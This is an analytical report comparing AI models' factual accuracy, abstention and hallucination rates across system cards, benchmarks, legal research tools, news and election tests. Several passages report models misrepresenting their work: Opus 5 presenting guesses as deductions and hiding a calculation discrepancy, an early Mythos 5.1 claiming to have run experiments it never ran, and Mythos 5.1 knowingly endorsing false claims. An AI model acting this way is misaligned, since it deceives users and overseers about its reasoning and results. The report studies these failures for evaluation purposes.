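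The same thing happened in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model sold under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

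Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only about 2% of the questions, whereas Google's Gemini 4 Argon often abstains. This figure and the net score imply that Mythos 5.1 got about 77.5% right and 20.5% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 91% by Artificial Analysis's formula.

Mythos 5.1's extra right answers and extra wrong answers roughly cancel out, so its net score is almost equal to that of Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 would probably suit someone compiling a list of leads to check, while Mythos 5 is the better choice for someone who will act on the answers without checking them.

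Outside tests of the Fable line also showed wide knowledge and frequent guessing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience and the highest overall index, but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one.

The net score of 67 for Fable 5.2, released in November, comes from Artificial Analysis's revised test, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's separate figures are useful because a net score like this does not show how often the model is wrong. A model could score 67 by answering 67% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by getting 83.5% right and 16.5% wrong.

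Copies of public test questions may end up in a model's training data. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, about six months after AA-Omniscience appeared. Anthropic says it tries to keep its alignment tests, which include this one, separate from its training data, but it does not report a check for leaked AA-Omniscience questions alongside the results.

The later cards also contain fewer tests of factual accuracy. The honesty sections for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 omit the false-premise questions and ECLeKTic, and their only closed-book benchmark is AA-Omniscience. Both cards report other multilingual tests as measures of capability, but they don't separate the answers into right, wrong and unsure, so readers cannot tell whether these models are as cautious in other languages as Mythos Preview was.

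Anthropic now measures input hallucinations in its automated behavioral audit, where one AI model puts Claude through thousands of simulated situations and another scores its conduct. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic cautions that they are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores can't be added to the series that began with Mythos Preview's 15.2% and 6.2%.

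### Scores that blend two models

Anthropic ran its factual tests of the September release on Mythos 5.1, but the public uses Fable 5.1. Programs called classifiers check conversations with Fable 5.1 for dangerous requests and, when triggered, can block the conversation or pass it to another model. In Anthropic's tests of the complete system, Opus 4.8 took over conversations about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 took over those about biology and research on AI. Opus 5 has a similar arrangement, with Opus 4.8 as its substitute.

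An outside tester who sends Fable 5.1 thousands of questions may therefore receive some answers from an older model. AA-Omniscience covers health, science and software engineering, where harmless questions could occasionally trigger a classifier.

The effect on an overall score is probably small. If Opus 5 answered 5% of the questions, and the two models' net scores on those questions differed by the usual 8 points, Fable 5.1's total would fall by only 0.4 points. The effect could be much larger within a single subject. If Opus 5 answered half of a set of virology questions, the result would reflect its performance almost as much as Fable 5.1's. This substitution is also a reason not to read too much into small differences between Anthropic's figures and those of outside testers.

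### Confident answers in Opus 5's training

A wrong answer on a benchmark does not show whether the model had any sign that it might be wrong. In the summary of Opus 5's system card, Anthropic reports finding "a surprising number of cases" in the training records in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

Reinforcement learning produces far more text than people can read, so Anthropic used a tool built on Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes, then summarize those summaries and pick out recurring or unusual behavior. Various Claude models also read about 400 episodes in full, and a person examined the notable claims directly. The evidence of uncertainty came from comparing the model's private reasoning with the reply meant for the user.

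In one example, the model had to work out how a flat pattern would fold into a cube. It reasoned that the answer to this sort of puzzle is usually B, so it would go with B. In its reply, it claimed to have looked at how the diagonal lines met at the edges and said B was the only option that fit. B may have been correct, but the model gave a false account of how it had reached that answer, which would have made a guess look like a deduction.

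Less often, the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on. When asked to score how likely a program was to compile, it repeatedly decided on 0.85 and then replied 0.82, without explanation.

Anthropic does not say how many cases it found. Most involved mathematics, and they came from training, where the model often has to answer to have any chance of a reward. They are therefore good evidence that Opus 5 can present a guess as a conclusion, but weak evidence of how often it does so when people ask it for facts.

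Anthropic monitored its employees' ordinary use of Opus 5 and some of its evaluations, and found seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one evaluation, the model calculated a company's working capital as $3,300. That wasn't among the options, so it chose $3,600 and left out a figure that would have exposed the discrepancy. The true rate may be higher than 0.01% because an automated monitor can miss cases. The category also excludes ordinary factual errors.

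Anthropic employees who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made overconfident, unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data, and then retracted them theatrically. Outside testers reported similar problems. Yet Opus 5 got nearly the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of overconfidence. The test gives the model an unfamiliar command-line tool and a colleague's command that does not work, then checks whether the model reads the documentation before running anything. A model can learn to read the documentation first and still be overconfident in other situations.

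Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Its review found no misrepresentations in the findings it checked, but concluded that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. The review also pointed to signs that Opus 5 could pass on claims from other AI agents without checking them. Anthropic revised the draft and said it would develop better measures of overconfidence. Anthropic evidently had some figures on the pilot users' complaints, but the published account of them still contains none.

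### Familiar names and missing facts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, proposed a partial explanation for why a model declines some questions it cannot answer but attempts others. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how these features influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

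The process they found has roughly three steps:

1. When a user asks a question, features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active by default.
2. If the question contains a familiar name, other features associated with known people and things suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. The model then gives an answer. If the name is unfamiliar, the default stays on and the model declines.

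The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it replied that it could not identify him. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, while the model processed the second question, and it answered that Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

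The same mistake can occur without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper by other people. When they asked about a less prominent researcher, it declined. They think the model recognized Karpathy's name, which turned off the default even though the model lacked information about which papers he had written.

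If that is right, errors of this kind are not inherent. The model could avoid them without learning every researcher's publications, by answering only when it has learned the particular fact rather than whenever it recognizes the person's name. Developers could try to train it to make that distinction, or use the features to detect a likely error before the user sees it. The experiment also supports the view that post-training can reduce a base model's errors, since declining by default is an assistant's behavior that text prediction would not obviously produce.

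But the mechanism does not explain every factual error. A model that has learned a wrong date from an unreliable website may treat it as known, and the mechanism would then be working as intended when it turns off the default. No model could perfectly distinguish familiar names from known facts on every question, so one that answers most questions may still make some mistakes. The study covered a few prompts on one small model, and the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study can't show what share of Fable 5.2's errors has this cause.

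More recent evidence suggests that models' internal activity sometimes shows signs that they are making something up. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In a session where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run nothing. The tool's descriptions of the model's activity at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

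In this case, the model apparently represented the claim as invented and made it anyway, so the problem was not mistaken familiarity. Such a signal could help developers catch fabrications. However, Anthropic looked mainly at conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so the examples do not show how often the signal is present. The tool's descriptions may also be inaccurate.

Mythos 5.1 also made statements that it had recognized as false in its written reasoning. On MASK it stayed honest in about 85% of cases, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. Anthropic traced the decline to developers' instructions that steered the model toward conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. The model recognized that the claim was false but went along with it because it judged the harm to be low. More knowledge would not prevent such errors, but training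 the model to refuse these instructions probably would, since earlier Claude models gave in less often.

### System cards and launch announcements

Anthropic disclosed the increase in wrong answers in the summaries of both the Opus 5 and the Mythos 5.1 cards, where readers would see it. Its launch announcements give more prominence to other kinds of evidence.

When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and expected the same of Fable 5. That assessment mostly concerns conduct, including deception, rather than factual accuracy. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty by mistake is not being deceptive, so Fable 5's rank of 15th at avoiding wrong answers is compatible with a low level of deception.

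The September announcement of Opus 5.5 leaves room for the same confusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports in its introduction the best result of any model so far on the automated behavioral audit. The safety improvements it describes are fewer irreversible actions, better respect for limits, and more resistance than Opus 5 to hidden malicious instructions.

The audit's published scores for misleading users cover behavior such as deception, omissions, and false claims to have finished a task, but they do not measure whether ordinary statements about the world are true. Opus 5 had the best audit results of any Claude model at its release, yet it gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience.

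Anthropic also says in the announcement that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains in coding, computer use, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks. As with o3 and Opus 5, these gains do not show that the model makes fewer factual errors.

The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) similarly highlights coding, reasoning and vision, and achievements such as a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic adds that testers found the models communicated more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer writing can help readers spot errors, but it can also make wrong answers more convincing.

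Anthropic has been open about corrections to its cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it added a list of corrections, including fixes to wrong model names on several charts and a wrong setting for one test. None concerned a factual-error rate, but outside researchers wanted this kind of disclosure from OpenAI when the hallucination figures for GPT-6 Astra changed without a footnote.

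## Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4: from frequent guessing to frequent abstention

Google's Gemini models used to guess at almost every question, but the newest ones often decline to answer. In November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro did not give a correct answer on the AA-Omniscience test, it gave a wrong one about nine times in ten. Gemini 4 Argon, public since October 2026, does so about one time in 23 on a revised version of the test. The change suggests how many errors a developer can remove by making a model abstain, and what the drawbacks are. Most of the evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, not from Google.

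### Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge and its guesses

When Google announced Gemini 3 Pro, it cited the model's accuracy on a SimpleQA test as evidence of its factual reliability. Three months later, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA and found that the model was far more accurate than the three rival models they tested, but that it abstained on only about 1% of the questions.

This guessing showed in Gemini 3 Pro's results on AA-Omniscience. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the model ranked first of 40 with a net score of 13, well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Only four models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because of its accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy. Its net score and hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 54% of the questions correctly and 41% incorrectly.

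Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model that Google released in December 2025, behaved similarly. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reports a hallucination rate of 91%, although Artificial Analysis also found its knowledge the most accurate of any model it had tested. Artificial Analysis later listed the model's accuracy as 54%. At that accuracy, a 91% hallucination rate means that the model answered about 42% of all the questions wrongly.

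### One sentence in the model cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) warns that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations." (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) It gives no hallucination rate and does not mention that the model rarely abstains. The two main risks it names are attempts to get around the model's safety training and worse performance in long conversations.

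The card's safety tests do cover one kind of factual error, because Google's safety policies prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, along with hate speech, harassment and other harmful content. The card reports that Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.4 percentage points on an automated test of these policies. But it gives neither model's score nor a separate result for medical advice, so readers cannot tell how often Gemini 3 Pro gives false medical information.

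Google repeated its stock warning about hallucinations in September 2026, in the card for a newer model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The warning is true of every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

In *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Werth contrasted Google with OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that the omission matters more because Google builds Gemini into Search, Gmail and Android. When Mashable asked about the lack of hallucination data, a Google spokesperson described how the company measures helpfulness, tone and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or echo their views). The spokesperson called improving factuality an ongoing scientific effort.

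Google has ways to measure factual errors. Its researchers produced SimpleQA Verified and a larger set of factuality tests called FACTS, and the company cited a SimpleQA result when it launched Gemini 3 Pro. It could have used the same test to report an error rate in the model card.

### Argon's results on two versions of the test

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and made it generally available on October 13. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on announcement day, reports its results on the original AA-Omniscience questions. The table compares them with the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. The percentages of wrong and other answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, are calculated from the published scores.

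| Original AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54% | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | 41% | 7.5% | 19% |
| Abstained or partly right | 5% | 42.5% | 18% |
| Hallucination rate | about 90% | 15% | 51% |
| Net score | 13 | 42 | 43 |

Argon gave fewer correct answers than Astra but also far fewer wrong ones, so their net scores were almost equal. Argon's net score was higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its accuracy was 5 points lower, so the improvement came from guessing less.

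On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the revised test, Argon has an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The removal probably does not explain the fall in the hallucination rate from 15%, because the formula for that rate excludes correct answers. Removing a question that Argon answered correctly therefore lowers only its accuracy. Google may have changed the model between the September preview and the October release, or Artificial Analysis may have run the test differently.

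Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. Models that were trained on the public questions should do better on those, but when v1.1 appeared, the 86 models tested scored on average just 0.2 points higher on the private ones. This is good evidence that training on the public questions was not widespread, although an average could hide one model that was trained on them.

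Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released after Argon, has a slightly lower hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, but wrongly presents it as a "meaningful error floor" for products that use the model. A model with at least 45% accuracy and a 4.2% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions. That figure isn't a minimum for products either, because they may supply the model with documents or let it search.

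The restriction to models with at least 45% accuracy is sensible, because a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 8%.

### What Google has said about the change

Google has described its research on factual accuracy in general terms. Google Research's *A New Era of Innovation* (2026), published four months before Argon's announcement, states that factuality work with Google DeepMind helped improve Gemini. It does not identify what Google changed in Argon.

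The scores suggest a change in post-training. Argon's accuracy fell a little while its abstentions rose sharply, as happened to the small models in the *TruthRL* experiment when researchers stopped scoring abstentions as errors. If Argon had made fewer errors because it had learned more facts, its accuracy should have risen. Google could have produced the same pattern in other ways, such as having the model check its own answers before replying.

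The launch material gives more attention to other abilities than to factual accuracy. The summary of the September announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), presents the model as suited to coding, office work and defense against cyberattacks. A Google DeepMind web page compares four Gemini 4 models with competitors on more than 20 benchmarks, none devoted to factual accuracy. Two are indirectly relevant. Half of the questions in HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, test knowledge, but Google reports a single score that doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The other is the general index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company that attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

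Some customers quoted on the page also make claims about accuracy. Kepler, a financial analysis company, reports that Gemini 4 matched its analysts' reference models on more than 99% of figures. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, found Argon 14% more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro. These claims are compatible with Argon's lower accuracy on AA-Omniscience, because both companies gave the model documents to work from. Box's figure is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. Kepler's leaves room for several errors, since a financial model with 500 figures could contain four that differ from the analysts' version and still meet the 99% claim.

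Google made a claim about hedging when it launched Argon. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, tested Google's wording with 20 prompts. It did not rank any models from the results, which was wise because the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points for a model that hedged on half the prompts.

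Google published a separate and much longer document on safety, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Most of its first 90 pages cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and the risk of losing control of AI systems. The report then covers the model's alignment, starting with whether the model cheats on tasks or oversteps its instructions.

### Argon or Fable 5.1

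Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have almost the same net score on v1.1, but they reach it in very different ways. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Fable 5.1, had disclosed that the underlying model abstains less than its predecessor. The table gives approximate results for 100 questions.

| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Hallucination rate | 4.3% | 70.0% |
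| Right, per 100 questions | 48 | 68 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 2 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly right, per 100 questions | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong, of questions answered right or wrong | 4% | 24% |
| Net score | 46.1 | 46.3 |

Argon's definite answers are right about 96% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. But Argon gives a definite answer to only half the questions, while Fable 5.1 gives one to about 90%.

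In effect, Fable 5.1 provides 40 more answers per 100 questions, of which 20 are right and 20 are wrong. The net score treats that as an even trade because it subtracts one point for an error. Few real tasks set the cost of an error at exactly the value of a correct answer, so the comparison changes with the penalty:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Argon's score | Fable 5.1's score |
|---|---|---|
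| 0 | 48.3 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 41.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 28.3 | −130.7 |

Fable 5.1 is clearly better for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does no harm, but Argon is much better for questions about drug interactions, where an error could injure someone.

Suppose an office worker has 100 questions like these, looks up every answer the model does not give, and trusts the rest. If a lookup takes five minutes, the worker spends about 250 minutes on lookups with Argon and 50 with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 saves 200 minutes but leaves 20 more errors in the work, so it is the better choice only if fixing an error takes less than ten minutes, or twice as long as a lookup. Many errors take far longer to fix, especially if a client is the first to notice them.

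This comparison is out of date for anyone choosing a model today. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on v1.1, which implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. It gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1, so it scores better whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Argon now comes out ahead only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so Anthropic could probably reduce its errors much further by making it abstain more.

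### How much of the error was a choice

On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Argon gave about 34 fewer wrong answers per 100 than Gemini 3 Pro, a drop of more than 80%, and only about four fewer right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's many wrong answers were not inherent in the technology, since a similar product from the same company could leave most of those questions unanswered.

Abstaining may lose Argon more than four correct answers in 100. Argon is a new model and may be able to answer questions that Gemini 3 Pro could not, in which case some of its abstentions hide correct answers. Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their consistency check to Gemini 3 Pro, which lost about one correct answer for every two errors removed, a considerably worse ratio than Argon's. Telling Argon to guess at every question, as they did with Claude Opus 4.5, would show how many correct answers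 it loses by abstaining.

A second drawback is that the model gives no complete answer to half the questions. This may not matter much in a product with search, where a model that recognizes it lacks a fact could look it up. AA-Omniscience can't measure this benefit because it is closed-book. But a developer who uses Argon without search or documents may find it unacceptable for half of users' hard questions to go unanswered, even if the answers the model does give are almost always right.

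About two wrong answers per 100 questions remain. Some of these may be errors in the test. If 3% of the questions were faulty, as in SimpleQA, and Argon's correct answers were marked wrong on half of those, test errors would account for 1.5 of the two. Others probably come from false statements in the training data or from facts that the model has mixed up. Abstention is a poor remedy for these errors because the model may assign them as much confidence as its correct answers, so avoiding them would mean withholding many correct answers too.

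Argon is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a finished product must often state falsehoods when it lacks knowledge. It is weaker evidence that errors can reach zero, and it is no evidence that they can reach zero in a model that answers nearly everything.

### Tests that give little credit for abstaining

AA-Omniscience suits a cautious model because abstaining costs it nothing. Other tests require the model to produce an answer. Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, combines four of them:

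- Parametric: closed-book questions about facts.
- Search: questions that the model answers with the help of a web search tool.
- Multimodal: questions about images.
- Grounding: long answers that must rely on a supplied document.

Other language models grade the responses, and the overall score is the average of the four parts. As with accuracy, an abstention lowers the score as much as an error does. A model that abstained on half of the closed-book questions and was otherwise perfect could score at most 87.5%. On the grounding test, a response also fails if it does not adequately address the request, so a model cannot pass by giving a short, safe reply.

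*Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the FACTS paper from Hacks/Hackers, reports that even the best models got facts wrong about one-third of the time. This overstates the result, because a response can fail without containing a false statement. Testing Argon on FACTS as well as AA-Omniscience would be useful, because FACTS could show whether the model's caution makes it less helpful when it has a document or a search tool. The benchmark tables on Google's Gemini 4 page do not include FACTS.

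Argon does less well on a test by Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. Vectara asks each model to summarize documents using only the information in them. A separate model then checks whether each summary is consistent with its document, and the hallucination rate is the share of inconsistent summaries. Argon's rate is 12.1%, or about one summary in eight.

Vectara's 12.1% is almost three times Argon's 4.3% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, but the two percentages measure different things. Vectara's is the share of summaries that contain at least one error. If every summary made ten claims and errors were independent, an error rate of about 1.3% per claim would produce that figure. Vectara also counts true additions that the document does not support, such as a founder's correct nationality.

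The result suggests that caution about facts from memory does not automatically carry over to writing from a document. The document already supplies the information needed, so "I don't know" is rarely an appropriate reply, and it would be useless to someone who wanted a summary. The model instead has to finish the task while leaving out each detail that the document does not support.

Some tests now reward that kind of restraint. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 tasks in 24 areas of law, and checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement still receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Refusing to do the work would not earn credit either, so a model must be both complete and accurate to succeed.

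## Accuracy claims tested by researchers, regulators and courts

In 2023 and 2024, sellers of AI research tools for lawyers said they had largely or entirely solved hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its assistant "does not make up facts", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, said its technology reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". None of these companies published clear evidence. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues checked the claims with the first preregistered test of such tools.

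### Legal research tools

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation. They first search a legal database, then give the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. This should help with obscure cases, because the model does not have to rely on its training alone. But the search may return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model may misinterpret a relevant case.

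Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not select ones that made the tools fail. SimpleQA, by contrast, did select questions that made models fail.

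They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The second condition makes their definition broader than factual error. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| Spring 2024 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
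|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, of complete answers | 21% | 44% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI often lacked the material for an answer because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. When it did give a complete answer, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw's tool, also from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for a response to count as hallucinated.

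People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 responses and gave 85% of them the same grade. That much disagreement could shift any one hallucination rate by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain why Westlaw hallucinated almost twice as often as the other tools.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no access to legal documents. That comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". In the *Nature* experiment on scoring rules, a similar instruction made models guess more.

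The vendors' claims could be consistent with these results because the vendors used "hallucination" in a narrower sense. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so in the narrow sense the citation was not a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would pass the same test. After the researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis wrote that its "promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

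Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One executive seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another meant any plausible but false response. The company also turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the researchers had released their first results. The original version of the study therefore left out the tool with the highest hallucination rate.

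These rates are now out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the test, and Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which is several generations old.

### Newer models and the same legal questions

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tested newer, general-purpose models on many of the Stanford questions. The benchmark has 250 questions about law (200 of them from Magesh and colleagues), 250 about research papers, 250 about medical guidelines and 200 about programming. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three answers. The instructions require the models to cite a source for each factual claim.

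For questions outside programming, an AI judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks up the source cited for each and reads the full text if it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source can't be found or doesn't support it. For programming questions, the judge checks whether the answer contains any invented software package or function. The table shows the results for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

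| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average error rate of the models tested. The average mixes two measures, since the programming row counts whole answers and the other rows count claims. The legal row therefore can't be compared with the 17% and 33% from 2024, which were shares of whole answers, to determine whether general-purpose models have become more accurate than the legal tools. Search did not eliminate errors on legal questions and barely changed GPT-5.2's rate there, although it greatly reduced both models' rates on research papers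 and medicine.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking with search got 0.8% of claims wrong on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while the average hallucination rate on Fan and colleagues' test was 38.2%. Part of the difference comes from the questions, which Fan and colleagues designed to call for details that rarely appear online. The rest comes from their counting true claims as hallucinations when the cited page did not support them, so the 38.2% is not the share of claims that were false.

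For research papers, the error rate depended heavily on how an error was defined. With search, Opus 4.5 cited a faulty reference for 7.0% of its claims, while its sources did not support 29.5% of them. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. A promise like LexisNexis's, that every citation leads to a real document, therefore addresses the smaller problem. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so the models were less able to check details.

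The AI judge agreed with two human graders on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. The result is good, but it comes from only ten answers, all about research papers. Fan and colleagues offer much less evidence that the judge can read court opinions correctly, which the 2024 legal tools often failed to do.

In their test, between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and outside programming the models hallucinated more in later answers. In a separate experiment with short questions, the models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline to answer. Both models in the table have since had several successors, so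 the 30% indicates how hard the task was in early 2026 rather than how well the best current model would do.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on current affairs. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the study, which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries carried out in 14 languages. Professional journalists graded the responses. They evaluated more than 3,000 in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide from the EBU and BBC.

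The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses and concluded that AI assistants are still not a reliable way to get the news. Sourcing problems, including missing attributions, were the most common and affected 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20% (EBU press release, 2025). The 20% figure is the better measure of how often the assistants misstated the news. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* uses the 45% figure and so treats every significant issue as a distortion.

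The 45% also combines results that differed widely between products. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its responses, mostly because 72% had a serious sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If the journalists graded equal numbers of responses from each product, the other three had a significant issue in about 35% of responses on average.

Journalists are well qualified to judge news answers, but their employers have a stake in the result, since people who get their news from an assistant may stop visiting the broadcasters' sites. Some of the faults the journalists looked for also call for editorial judgment. The companion guide lists as problems an inappropriate tone and a refusal to answer a legitimate question about the news, although a refusal contains no false statement.

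A BBC study from February 2025 found a significant issue in 51% of responses to questions about BBC news. ASIS International compares the newer results with that study and reports that the share had fallen to 37% within the year. All of these figures predate the current models.

### Answers about voting

Voting rules are hard for chatbots to state accurately. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of six leading models, notes that the rules differ between states and often between counties, and may change from one election to the next. A model can therefore give outdated information even if its training data were correct, and a search may return last year's deadline.

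The largest test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and covered 63 closely contested races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, describes 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The consultancy Dewey Digital took the questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. They are more typical of what voters ask than questions designed to make models fail, although people may phrase things differently to a chatbot.

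In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. Gardner reports that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The risk varied by product, with such errors in a third of Claude's voting answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product gave the same number of answers, such errors appeared in about 7% of the other four products' answers.

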